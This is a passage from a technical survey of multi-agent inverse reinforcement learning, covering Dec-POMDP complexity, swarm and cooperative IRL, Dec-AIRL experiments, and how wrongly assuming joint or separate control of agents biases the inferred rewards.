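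Neither robot could work out from its own camera that B should hold back, so this has to be decided before the round begins. According to *Decentralized POMDPs*, a textbook chapter, the common assumption is that a single computer works out the joint plan in advance and gives each agent its part. Alternatively, each agent can run the same planning algorithm in parallel. In either case the plan takes every agent's rule into account, and in some versions each agent receives the whole joint policy.

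The Dec-POMDP thus drops only the last of the three claims in the single-planner assumption, which is that agents share their information while they act. It keeps the shared reward and the joint choice of policy. An analyst who fits a Dec-POMDP to observed behaviour assumes that the agents had something like a planning phase, or that practice had the same effect. This is reasonable for a firefighting crew that trains together, but not for people who met that morning.

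### Why the forward problem is so hard

Planning becomes much harder when the agents no longer share information. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint policy for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-hard, even with two agents. NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. The planning problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and under a standard conjecture its worst cases take more than exponential time. A single planner who sees the full state can find the best policy in polynomial time.

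Counting policies illustrates the difference. Suppose each of two agents has two actions and two possible observations per step. Over three steps, an agent can have any of seven observation histories when it acts, so it has $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies, and the pair has 16,384. Over four steps the pair has about a billion, and over five about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. Good algorithms don't list them all, and the theorem concerns the worst case, but exact solutions are infeasible for most teams of practical interest.

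With a centralized controller, an analyst can check that a joint policy is optimal by changing one joint action at a time, as Lin and colleagues do. With private observations, changing one agent's rule at a time shows only that the policy is person-by-person optimal. To confirm that it is team-optimal, the analyst has to compare it with every rival joint policy. Each comparison gives one condition, which is still linear in the reward. The lift problem has three rival policies, and the five-step problem has $4.6 \times 10^{18}$.

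Many IRL methods avoid listing the conditions. They guess a reward, find the best behaviour for it, compare that behaviour with the recordings and adjust the guess. Here, each round requires solving a Dec-POMDP or something close to one. In practice the method uses an approximate solver, whose mistakes affect the inferred reward. If the solver gets stuck on a poor joint policy when given the true reward, that policy won't match the recordings, and the method will move away from the true reward.

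### Identical agents in a swarm

One way out is to assume that all the agents are alike. Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, do this for systems such as flocks and schools of fish, where they consider the central mediator of Natarajan and colleagues clearly inappropriate. Their model has $N$ interchangeable agents, each of which sees only its neighbourhood. In swarm state $s$, agent $n$ observes $\xi^{n}(s)$, chooses its action by the common policy $\pi$ and receives the reward

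$$R(\xi^{n}(s)) .$$

The agents therefore share a reward function but can receive different rewards at the same moment. A bird flying in line with its neighbours may receive a high reward while one that has strayed receives a low one. Šošić and colleagues call their model a subclass of Dec-POMDPs, but in a Dec-POMDP as Amato defines it, both birds would receive the same reward.

The reduction to single-agent IRL relies on symmetry. Let $V^{n}(s \mid \pi)$ be the discounted reward that agent $n$ can expect from swarm state $s$ when everyone follows $\pi$. The agent doesn't know $s$, so Šošić and colleagues average this value over the states that fit its observation $o$, which gives a local value $V^{n}(o \mid \pi)$. Swapping the positions of two agents only swaps their names. Hence, if the starting distribution treats all agents alike,

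$$V^{m}(o \mid \pi) = V^{n}(o \mid \pi) \quad \text{for all } m, n .$$

Under the equation, two agents would have the same prospects if they made the same observation, but they need not do equally well at any given moment.

The analyst can now study one typical agent and treat the other $N-1$ as its environment. Given a guess at the reward, the algorithm looks for a policy that is the best response to a swarm in which everyone else uses it too. Next it computes the average feature counts over the whole swarm,

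$$\hat\mu(\pi) = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \phi(\xi^{n}(s_t)),$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of an observation, and passes them to Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin rule. That last step is exactly what it would be for a single agent, except that one recording of a swarm supplies $N$ partly independent samples.

Šošić and colleagues also derive a condition like Ng and Russell's. If the policy prescribes action $a_1$, then it is optimal when

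$$P_o\,(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a .$$

Here $P_a$ contains the swarm's transition probabilities when one agent takes action $a$ and the others follow the policy, and $P_o$ averages over the states that the agent can't tell apart. Removing $P_o$ gives the condition for an agent that sees everything, which fewer rewards satisfy. The same thing happens in the lift example, where only the observer who assumed the robots had full information had to rule out valuable crates for B.

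None of the three claims holds in this model. The agents don't share information, and each collects its own reward. Nobody chooses the joint policy as a whole, because the algorithm stops at a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Two hunters who both hunt hare are in such an equilibrium. So are agents who never give way when doing so would lower their own reward by 1 and spare a neighbour a loss of 3, although a team maximising total reward would always give way. The problem becomes a single-agent one because the agents are interchangeable, not because a planner controls them.

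In the main test, the demonstrators were 200 simulated particles in the Vicsek model, a standard model of flocking. Each particle turns to the average heading of its neighbours, with random errors of about 10°. The inferred reward was highest for particles heading the same way as their neighbours, and a swarm trained on it became nearly as well aligned as the original. This swarm did better than swarms trained on a simple hand-made reward or on feature counts from a single particle. A second test, with a 100 × 100 grid of atoms that each copied the majority of their 24 nearest neighbours, gave similar results.

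Neither test had a true reward to recover, because the demonstrators followed fixed rules. The tests therefore show that a local reward can reproduce the behaviour, but not that the agents lacked a planner. Šošić and colleagues say that, for arbitrary demonstrators, they can't rule out a central controller with access to the whole state.

### Learning a common reward from pairs of people

In *Dec-AIRL*, Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) want a robot to learn from two people working together and then take the place of one of them. They use a Dec-MDP, a relative of the Dec-POMDP in which the agents' views together make up the full state. The global state is $s = (s_i, s_j)$, where agent $i$ sees only $s_i$ and agent $j$ sees only $s_j$. The agents share one reward, $R(s, \mathbf a)$. The model can split this reward into a part for each agent when the two don't interact, but when they might collide,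 the reward depends on both.

Planning can remain hard even when two agents have complementary views. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, prove that solving a Dec-MDP remains NEXP-complete even if the agents only have to reach a goal. The problem drops to NP-complete when neither agent can affect the other's transitions or observations. Two workers who reach for the same objects don't meet that condition, so Dec-AIRL uses an approximate solver.

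The method trains two components against each other. A classifier, or discriminator, receives a state and joint action and estimates the probability that they came from the human recordings rather than the current learned policies:

$$D_\theta = \frac{e^{f_\theta}}{e^{f_\theta} + \pi}, \qquad R = \log D_\theta - \log(1 - D_\theta) = f_\theta - \log \pi .$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a neural network and $\pi$ the probability that the current policies assign to the joint action. The reward is high where the classifier finds the behaviour typical of the people. Each round has four steps:

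1. Run the current pair of policies to generate joint behaviour.
2. Train the classifier to tell it from the recordings.
3. Compute the new reward from the classifier.
4. Improve both policies on that reward, and start again.

In the fourth step, a single critic network estimates the value of the global state, while two separate policy networks each choose one agent's actions from that agent's local state. After training, the agents use only the policy networks. Of the three claims, Dec-AIRL keeps the shared reward and the jointly chosen policy but drops shared information during the task. Training chooses the policies jointly, but it is not guaranteed to find the best pair.

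This method returns only the common reward, so it doesn't have to divide a total between two people, but it gives an analyst less information about what each person values than its name suggests. It also doesn't test whether the reward was common. Suresh and colleagues explain that, at the optimum, $f_\theta$ approximates the demonstrators' advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. The advantage depends on how the partner behaves as well as on what the team values, so it may not carry over to a different partner.

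### The feeding and sorting experiments

The first experiment simulated a robot arm feeding a seated person, who moves towards the spoon. The demonstrations came from a pair of policies trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers compared Dec-AIRL with two methods that assume full knowledge of the state: MA-AIRL, which models a Markov game in equilibrium, and Co-GAIL, which uses a multi-agent decision process. When they tested the policies, they added a small error to the robot's reading of the person's state. The results are averages over 100 episodes. An adverse interaction is any contact with the person other than at the mouth.

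| Policy | Steps to finish | Adverse interactions | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

The two baselines trained on exact information about the person but had to act on inexact information, while Dec-AIRL learned from the start to rely on what the robot can observe. A baseline trained with the same errors in its information might have done better. The comparison is therefore good evidence against giving a robot a policy that needs unavailable information, but weaker evidence about which method infers the better reward.

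For the second experiment, Suresh and colleagues filmed four teams of two people sorting artificial onions while facing each other across a table. Each team sorted ten batches of ten onions, which gave 40 recordings and about 25,000 joint state-action pairs. Each sorter's state records where the onion and the hand are, whether the onion looks good or bad, and whether the other person is reaching at the same time, for a total of 96 combinations. Each sorter can look for an onion, pick it up, inspect it, put it back, throw it in the bin or wait.

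Here an adverse interaction means that both workers reach for an onion, or put one back, at the same time. Across 2,304 states, the best Dec-AIRL policy led to 27 of these, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL. One reason these interactions happen is that a robot can't see the far side of the onion in the person's hand. If it wrongly assumes that the person has found a blemish and will use the bin, it may put its own onion back on the table just as the person does.

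The researchers then put the learned policies on a physical robot arm, which sorted onions with members of their lab for five sessions of ten onions. Recall, the share of blemished onions that ended up in the bin, was 0.75 with Dec-AIRL, 0.6 with MA-AIRL and 1.0 for two people. Precision, the share of binned onions that were blemished, was 0.6 with either method and 0.8 for two people. On the rounded averages, one blemished onion was left on the table per session with Dec-AIRL and two with MA-AIRL. This difference is too small to show that one method is better, and the human partners followed a fixed routine in any case.

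### When people can join and leave

In Dec-AIRL, both agents are present throughout. *Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suresh, Jain and colleagues, 2024) extends it to teams whose membership changes, such as a robot that assembles furniture alone and calls a person over when it needs help. The model adds a label $c$ for the current team, and actions such as calling for help change the probability of each possible next team $c'$. The agents present still share one reward, and the training loop is the same except that the classifier also takes the team label as input.

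They define the value of a team state by the equation

$$V(s_c) = \max_{\mathbf a_c} \Big[ R(s_c, \mathbf a_c, c) + \gamma \sum_{c'} \sum_{s'_{c'}} \Pr(c', s'_{c'} \mid c, s_c, \mathbf a_c)\, V(s'_{c'}) \Big].$$

The maximisation picks the best joint action separately for each full team state. Members who see only their own part of that state may be unable to carry out the result, so the equation describes a centralized controller. In the lift example, B would deliver when A's aisle is empty and hold back when it isn't, which would give the team ¾ instead of ½, but B can't tell these cases apart. $V$ is therefore an upper limit on what such a team can achieve. However, each policy that the method trains takes only its own agent's state as input. The training keeps and drops the same claims as Dec-AIRL, but the equation on its own would keep all three.

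Suresh and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, using demonstrations they generated themselves. In a firefighting game on a 3×3 grid, up to three agents put out three fires of different sizes, and each agent present adds a penalty. With three agents, the open method had them active for 12.4, 9.3 and 8.3 steps and earned a reward of 37.9 per episode. Ordinary Dec-AIRL had all three active for 10.3 steps and earned 35.7. In a simulated table assembly, the open method used the person for 13.2 of 19.6 steps and earned 4.1, while Dec-AIRL used the person for all 16.3 steps and earned 1.7. Part of the open method's advantage arises because Dec-AIRL's closed model cannot bring someone in later.

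In a pilot study, six participants each assembled a table twice with a real robot arm, in two different orders. Every trial succeeded. The two orders took 387 and 348 seconds on average, and the person was involved for 329 and 272 of those seconds, after the robot's call. The reported saving of 18.39% is the average share of the task that had passed before that call. The saving is relative to a hypothetical baseline in which the person stands by from the start, which the study did not test.

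The researchers also encouraged participants to follow the learned human policy and to cooperate when the robot asked for help. The robot's policy was trained jointly with the human policy and is suited to a partner who follows it. The study doesn't show how the robot would do with someone who assembles a table in their own way.

### A coordinator for a person and a robot

All these methods assume an observer outside the team, but *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the observer a member of it. The observer is a robot that plays a game with a person, and both receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The person knows the reward parameter $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it. Both see the state and each other's actions. The robot has to learn what the person wants while helping to achieve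 it.

This is a Dec-POMDP, but one with very little private information. Only the person holds any, and it is a single fact that never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a problem with one decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both parties see but doesn't know $\theta$. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and hands the person a decision rule

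$$\delta^H : \Theta \to A^H ,$$

which gives an action for every value that $\theta$ might have. The person looks up the true value and acts. The coordinator, seeing the action and knowing the rule, updates its belief about $\theta$.

Suppose a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The coordinator could tell the person to slice bread if they want a sandwich and chop tomatoes if they want soup, and tell the robot to prepare meat. If the person chops tomatoes, the robot knows that they want soup. The coordinator faces an ordinary partially observable decision problem with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include every agent's private history, which grows at each step. Here the robot's belief about $\theta$ and the current state are enough for an optimal joint policy.

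The number of instructions is still a problem, because there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ possible rules for the person and $|A^R|$ actions for the robot. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. Consider a plan for the robot that consists of an action $a^R$ now and a follow-up plan $v(a^H)$ for each thing the person might do. A person who knows $\theta$ and this plan can work out which action is best. The value of the plan in state $s$, which here includes $\theta$, is then

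$$\alpha(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s') .$$

The maximisation inside the equation finds the person's best action for each $\theta$ separately. Together these actions make up the best rule, so the algorithm has to search only over the robot's actions. Malik and colleagues prove that this loses nothing. They timed both versions on a cooking task with two ingredients, where each party can add either ingredient or do nothing:

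| Possible recipes | Instructions, original version | Robot actions, new version | Time, original version | Time, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | 3 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | 3 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

### Why the person is a partner

In ordinary IRL, the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. In the cooperative game, the person chooses actions knowing that the robot will learn from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

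Let $\theta = 0.49$, so that staples are worth slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a demonstrator who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that uses ordinary IRL then infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person instead makes one of each, losing 0.02 at the start, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

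In the optimal joint policy, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that expects this policy correctly infers that $\theta$ is in this range. An ordinary IRL observer would conclude that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, the only value at which a demonstrator who ignores the robot might choose one of each.

In one cooking task, the optimal joint policy has a person who wants a sandwich do nothing at first, because adding an ingredient that also belongs in the soup could confuse the robot. An observer who assumed that every action served the meal directly would misread the wait as wasted time. In simulations by Malik and colleagues, pairs that used the cooperative solution always prepared the right meal, while pairs that relied on ordinary IRL failed up to half the time.

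Cooperative IRL keeps the assumption of a shared reward, which is part of the game's definition. It also keeps the assumption of joint choice, since the optimal pair of policies is the best the two agents can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person learns $\theta$. It drops the assumption of shared information only for the value of $\theta$, which only the person learns. The inference therefore differs from that of Natarajan and colleagues, whose agents already know their common reward while an outsider tries to infer it. The cooperative game has one unknown reward, the person's, so it doesn't give an analyst a way to separate the rewards of several demonstrators.

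The joint choice is also the least realistic part. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction assumes someone can program both parties to follow a coordinated policy, which is clearly infeasible when one is a person. They leave open how the two would settle on the same policy pair when several are optimal. Malik and colleagues relax the requirement that the person act perfectly. In their more general update, the person chooses each action with a probability that depends on its value, for example in proportion to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the value and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. But those values still depend on the robot's plan, so even a person who makes mistakes has to know how the robot will respond.

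## Checking how much coordination the model grants the agents

Agents can share a reward without a single planner choosing all their actions at once. An analyst who assumes such a planner can infer the wrong reward, even when the agents do share one. Roboticists often make this assumption when modeling pedestrians, for good practical reasons.

### One brain for everyone in the hallway

A robot moving through a busy hallway has to predict where people will walk. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) predict all the paths together. They apply the maximum entropy formula of Ziebart and colleagues, with costs in place of rewards, to composite trajectories, each containing the paths of everyone in the encounter.

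The features include travel time, speed, acceleration, and closeness to walls and other people. Each feature is summed over all the pedestrians, and the same weights apply to everyone. Another distribution of the same form covers discrete choices, such as whether two people pass each other on the left or the right.

The model assumes that only the group's total cost matters, so a pedestrian will probably take a small detour if it saves someone else a larger one. It also draws everyone's path at once, so if one person swings wide, the other paths in the same draw already allow for it. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, describe this as giving all the agents one "brain", with instant communication and perfect coordination. They consider it an overly altruistic view of the world.

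Kretzschmar and colleagues modelled people this way partly because people do cooperate to avoid collisions. Another reason was that the robot's path depends on what people will do, which in turn depends on the robot's path. The joint model avoids this circularity by predicting both at once, and the robot then follows its own part of the prediction.

The joint model also helps with the "freezing robot problem". When two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor, a planner that treats them as moving obstacles may find no way through. The joint model predicts that they will make room. In ten simulated hallway scenes, a conventional planner with a safe clearance had to stop the robot in 60% of the time steps, while the joint model never did. But the simulated pedestrians replayed recorded movements of two people stepping around a third, so they made room whatever the robot did.

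In *Predicting actions to act predictably*, Pfeiffer, Schwesinger and colleagues (2016) also use a maximum entropy model of joint behaviour. They argue that people can predict a robot more easily if it moves like a person, which helps everyone get past each other.

Kretzschmar and colleagues trained and tested the joint model on 81 encounters among four people in a laboratory and 71 encounters at a hotel entrance. Its predictions were more accurate than those of three earlier methods, including the one in *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2012). Ten people also watched animations of real and generated paths. They judged 68% of the joint model's paths to be human and correctly recognised 79% of the real ones.

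However, none of these comparisons kept the same costs and removed only the coordination, so they don't show whether pedestrians coordinate as closely as the model assumes, or whether the weights measure what pedestrians care about.

Kretzschmar and colleagues say that the assumption of cooperation fails in evacuations, where each person looks after their own interests. Pfeiffer and colleagues drove their robot more than 4 km in a public setting and found that models learned from people interacting with each other did not hold for people interacting with the robot. Many pedestrians wanted to test its brakes, and someone who steps in front of a robot to do that is not trying to keep the total cost low.

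### Two walkers who share a reward

Muench and colleagues isolate the effect of coordination by giving two simulated walkers exactly the same reward. They compare two maximum entropy models. The joint-control model treats the pair as a single agent that chooses both steps $u_1$ and $u_2$ together:

$$\pi(u_1, u_2 \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{Q(x,\,u_1,\,u_2)} .$$

In the separate-control model, each walker has its own policy:

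$$\pi_i(u_i \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{Q_i(x,\,u_i)}, \qquad Q_i(x,u_i) = \mathbb{E}_{u_j \sim \pi_j}\big[\, r(x', u_1, u_2) + V_i(x') \,\big] ,$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $V_i$ the value of continuing from it. Each walker sees both positions and knows how the other tends to act, but doesn't know what step the other is about to take. It therefore averages over the possibilities.

The shared reward at each step is

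$$r = -0.2\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2) \;-\; 1.0\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2) \;-\; 3.0\,(u_1 + u_2)^2 ,$$

where $x_i$ is walker $i$'s position relative to a common goal. The terms penalise distance from the goal, long steps, and steps that don't cancel out. One walker starts at $(20, 20)$ and the other at $(20, -20)$. When they move towards each other, their steps cancel and the last penalty disappears. When they move side by side towards the goal, their steps add up and the penalty is large. The walkers are thus drawn together on the way, which Muench and colleagues compare to people forming a small group.

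The researchers ran each model 2,000 times for 14 steps, and the mean actions were practically identical. We should expect this because the reward has a single peak, so if neither walker can improve the average plan alone, they can't improve it together either. In a stag hunt, by contrast, even the average behaviour could differ between the two kinds of control.

The variation around the average was very different. Under joint control, the two walkers' deviations had a correlation of −0.7, and their variance was 1.9 times as large as under separate control. When one walker took an unusually long step to the left, the other tended to take an unusually long one to the right, so the pair avoided most of the penalty. Separately controlled walkers can't coordinate this way, so each has to stay closer to its average step.

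The correlation under separate control was −0.1 rather than zero, probably because both walkers see where the last step took them. If one has strayed, both adjust on the next step, and with this reward they adjust in opposite directions.

Muench and colleagues then tried to recover the reward from the behaviour, using the separate-control model each time:

| Data | Distance weight | Step weight | Interaction weight |
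|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Recovered from separate control | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Recovered from joint control | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

When the model assumed the wrong kind of control, the inferred weights were about half their true size. Their ratios were nearly right, so the inferred reward still predicts roughly the right average path. But in a maximum entropy model, smaller weights imply a less reliable agent. The separate-control model can't represent two walkers deliberately deviating together, so it attributes their larger deviations to carelessness.

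The paper tests only the case where the model assumes too little coordination between the walkers. An analyst who wrongly assumes a single planner makes the opposite mistake by fitting a joint-control model to agents who act separately. The walkers were also simulated. The journal version, Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021), *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, leaves out the comparison with joint control.

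### The opposite mistake in one step

A short calculation, which is not in Muench and colleagues' paper, shows what can happen in the other direction. Suppose two cooks each add salt to the same soup. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be how much more or less they add than the recipe asks for, and let both receive

$$r = -a\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2) - b\,(u_1 + u_2)^2, \qquad a = 1,\; b = 3 .$$

The weight $a$ is how much they mind departing from their own measured amounts, and $b$ is how much they mind the soup having the wrong total.

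Under joint control, the probability of a pair of amounts is proportional to $e^{r}$. This is a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and inverse covariance

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2(a+b) & 2b \\ 2b & 2(a+b) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 6 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{so the covariance is}\quad \frac{1}{28}\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -6 \\ -6 & 8 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Each cook's amount has variance 8/28 = 2/7, and the correlation is −6/8 = −0.75. If one cook adds too much, the other usually adds too little.

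Under separate control, neither cook knows what the other is adding. The other's average deviation is zero, so the term that links them, $-2b\,u_1u_2$, averages out. The two amounts are then independent, each with probability proportional to $e^{-(a+b)u_i^2} = e^{-4u_i^2}$ and variance 1/8. Each cook measures more carefully than under joint control because the other won't correct any mistakes.

Now suppose an analyst records the separate cooks and fits the joint-control model. The inverse covariance of the data has 8 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Matching this to the model's formula requires $2b = 0$ and $2(a+b) = 8$, so

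$$a = 4, \qquad b = 0 .$$

The cooks care three times as much about how salty the soup is as about their own amounts, but the analyst concludes that they are fussy about their own measuring and don't care about the soup. If they could coordinate and cared about the total, they would compensate for each other's mistakes. They don't compensate, so the analyst, whose model assumes they can coordinate, mistakes the missing correlation for a lack of concern about what the other cook does.

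All four combinations of data and model give:

| How the cooks acted | Model fitted | Result (truth: $a = 1$, $b = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly | Joint control | $a = 1$, $b = 3$ |
| Jointly | Separate control | $a + b = 1.75$ |
| Separately | Separate control | $a + b = 4$ |
| Separately | Joint control | $a = 4$, $b = 0$ |

The separate-control model recovers only the sum of the weights here, because a cook who doesn't know the other's amount has the same reason to be careful however that sum is divided. In Muench and colleagues' experiment, the average paths provided the information about the ratios.

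The second row corresponds to the experiment they ran. The inferred total is too small by a factor of 16/7, or about 2.3. This is also the ratio of the variances under the two kinds of control. In general, the ratio is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation under joint control. A correlation of −0.7 gives about 1.96, close to the 1.9 Muench and colleagues measured.

The mistake in the last row is harder to detect, because joint control with $a = 4$ and $b = 0$ predicts exactly the same behaviour as separate control with the true weights. More recordings of the same cooks would not reveal it, but it would show if they began to watch each other and coordinate. The true reward predicts that their amounts would then have a correlation of −0.75, while the inferred reward predicts no change.

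### When the average behaviour helps

The calculation is an extreme case, because the average amounts give no information about the weights. The walkers' average path is more informative. If they didn't mind taking steps that add up, they would head straight for the goal instead of first closing the gap between them.

To see what difference this makes, suppose the analyst already knows that $b$ is three times $a$ and only has to find their overall scale. A maximum entropy fit sets the scale by matching the average penalty in the data. With the true weights, the average penalty is 1 under either kind of control:

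$$\text{joint: } \;1\cdot\tfrac{4}{7} + 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{7} = 1, \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \;1\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = 1 .$$

The joint-control model therefore returns the correct weights, $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, even though the cooks acted separately. But it overstates their coordination, predicting a correlation of −0.75 when the actual correlation is zero.

The walkers start 20 units from the goal in each direction, so their average path should tightly constrain the ratios of the weights. A joint-control model fitted to separate walkers would then come close to the true reward, although nobody has reported testing this. The risk of inferring the wrong reward is greater when agents settle into a routine, such as two people who carry boxes along the same corridor all day. Their average behaviour hardly changes, so most of the information about how they affect each other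 is in the small variations.

### Treating the partner as an obstacle

An analyst who doubts that the agents were jointly controlled might model each one alone and treat the other as an obstacle that follows its recorded path. This removes the joint planner but wrongly assumes that a walker knows exactly where its partner will go next. In the soup example, each cook would know how much the other is about to add. If we fit this model to cooks who acted separately, we again get $a = 4$ and $b = 0$.

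Muench and colleagues tested this approach on two walkers who acted separately and, in this case, had different rewards. It returned weights of about 0.12, 0.72 and 2.05 for the walker whose true weights were 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0, and about 0.25, 1.03 and 1.95 for the one whose true weights were 0.4, 1.5 and 2.5. The estimates are between 61% and 78% of the true values, and rescaling can't correct them because the shortfall differs from weight to weight.

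The obstacle model also rules out any influence on the partner. Neumeyer and colleagues simulated a leader who is rewarded when a follower reaches a certain place, and a follower who is drawn to the leader. The leader's true weight on this reward was 25. Their separate-control model estimated it at 23.9, but the obstacle model estimated it at 0. The obstacle model treats the follower's path as fixed, so the leader's behaviour appears unrelated to where the follower ends up.

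The approach works better when agents mainly need to stay out of each other's way. In a simulated crossing where each agent's true penalty weight for being close was 8, the obstacle model returned weights of 6.1 and 6.3, and the separate-control model returned 7.1 and 7.3. The researchers fixed all the other weights at their true values, which made the problem easier.

### Comparing the correlations

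An analyst can check whether a joint-control model grants the agents too much coordination by comparing how their deviations vary together with what each model predicts:

1. Estimate each agent's average action for each state, including the positions of the other agents.
2. Subtract this average from the action that the agent took, and correlate the agents' remaining deviations at the same step.
3. Simulate both models from the same states, using the same reward, and calculate the same correlation.

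Subtracting an average that depends on the current state removes the agents' responses to each other's earlier moves, so the separate-control model predicts a correlation of zero. If we subtract only a single average path, those responses remain and can produce some correlation even when the agents act separately, as the walkers' −0.1 shows.

The size and sign of the correlation under joint control depend on the reward. In the soup example, the correlation is $-b/(a+b)$. It would be positive if the cooks were rewarded for adding the same amount. A small correlation is therefore evidence against joint control only if the analyst has independent reason to think that the agents' actions affect each other's results. That reason can come from the average behaviour or from knowledge of the task, such as knowing that both cooks are salting one pot. If the analyst estimates $b$ from the same deviations,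 the estimate can be zero, and the joint-control model then passes the check.

The amount of data needed depends on how strongly the agents interact. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from $n$ independent steps is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 steps the typical error is 0.1, small enough to tell −0.75 from zero. If $b$ is only a tenth of $a$, joint control predicts a correlation of about −0.09, and it takes roughly 500 steps for the typical error to fall to half that size.

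The length of a step also affects this check. Two people can see and respond to each other within a second, so if the recording has only one step per second, separate control can look like joint control. Repeating the check with shorter steps helps tell the two kinds of control apart. If the people are reacting to each other, one person's deviation should follow the other's, so much of the correlation should move from the same step to later ones.

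## Handling several joint policies that are equally good for the team

A team reward often has more than one team-optimal joint policy. Suppose two cars meet on a road with no markings. They earn 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they choose different sides and crash. If an observer sees them keep left at every meeting, the reward explains why they choose the same side but not why they choose the left. Explaining that choice requires a convention, which a model containing only a reward doesn't include.

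A single agent can also face ties, for example between two equally short routes, but it does equally well whichever it picks. So does a centralized controller, which picks for every agent. Agents that choose separately must all pick the same optimal joint policy. If one car follows the keep-left policy and the other follows the keep-right policy, they crash, even though each is doing its part of an optimal plan. A planner can prevent this by giving each agent its part beforehand, which Amato calls trivial when all the agents see the full state. If each agent works out the plan itself, they must also all break ties in the same way.

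### How agents settle on one policy

*Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) examines how agents that share a reward can coordinate their individual policies. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) mentions three ways to do this: communication, an imposed convention, or learning to coordinate through repeated play.

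Agents can choose among equally good joint policies by convention, communication or learning, and each method leaves a different record for an observer. One convention that always works is to number the agents and their actions, and have everyone choose the optimal joint action that comes first in that order. The record then shows only one of the tied policies. Agents that communicate can make a new choice each time, so several of the tied policies may appear. Agents that learn to coordinate will fail at first and then settle on one policy.

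Claus and Boutilier gave two learners a game in which either of two matching choices earned a reward of 10 and any other combination earned nothing. The learners soon coordinated, settling on each option in about half of the 100 trials. The reward and the learning method were the same in every trial. An observer who arrived after learning would see consistent behaviour, with no sign that the learners could have settled on the other option.

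*Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999) lets agents consider the state of their coordination when they plan, so they can decide whether to enter a situation that requires coordination. This creates another problem for the observer. Suppose two agents can take a safe job with a reward of 6, or a joint job with a reward of 10 that they get only if both pick the same one of two equivalent methods. If they have no convention and only one attempt, they will match half the time. The joint job's average reward is then 5, so they take the safe job. An observer who assumes a single planner concludes that the joint job's reward is at most 6.

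If the agents face this choice at every step, they can attempt the joint job with random choices until their choices match, then repeat the ones that worked. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth about 91, compared with 60 for always taking the safe job. The same agents would therefore seek out the joint job when they choose repeatedly, even though they would avoid it for the same reward if they chose only once.

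### The claim that the cooperative strategy is unique

A utilitarian cooperative strategy, which maximises the players' total value, always exists because one of a finite number of joint actions must have the highest total. It isn't always unique, although Lin and colleagues write that it is easy to show both existence and uniqueness in any game. Their definition requires only that no other joint action has a higher total. In the example of the two cars, keeping left and keeping right both meet this condition, so only the total value is unique. The paper later refers to "any" such strategy, which makes sense only if there can be several.

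The mistake matters because the likelihood gives probability 1 to every cooperative strategy, which makes sense only if there is one such strategy. Under the two cars' true reward, keeping left and keeping right each get probability 1, but the probabilities of alternatives can't sum to more than 1. Under the zero reward, all four joint actions get probability 1.

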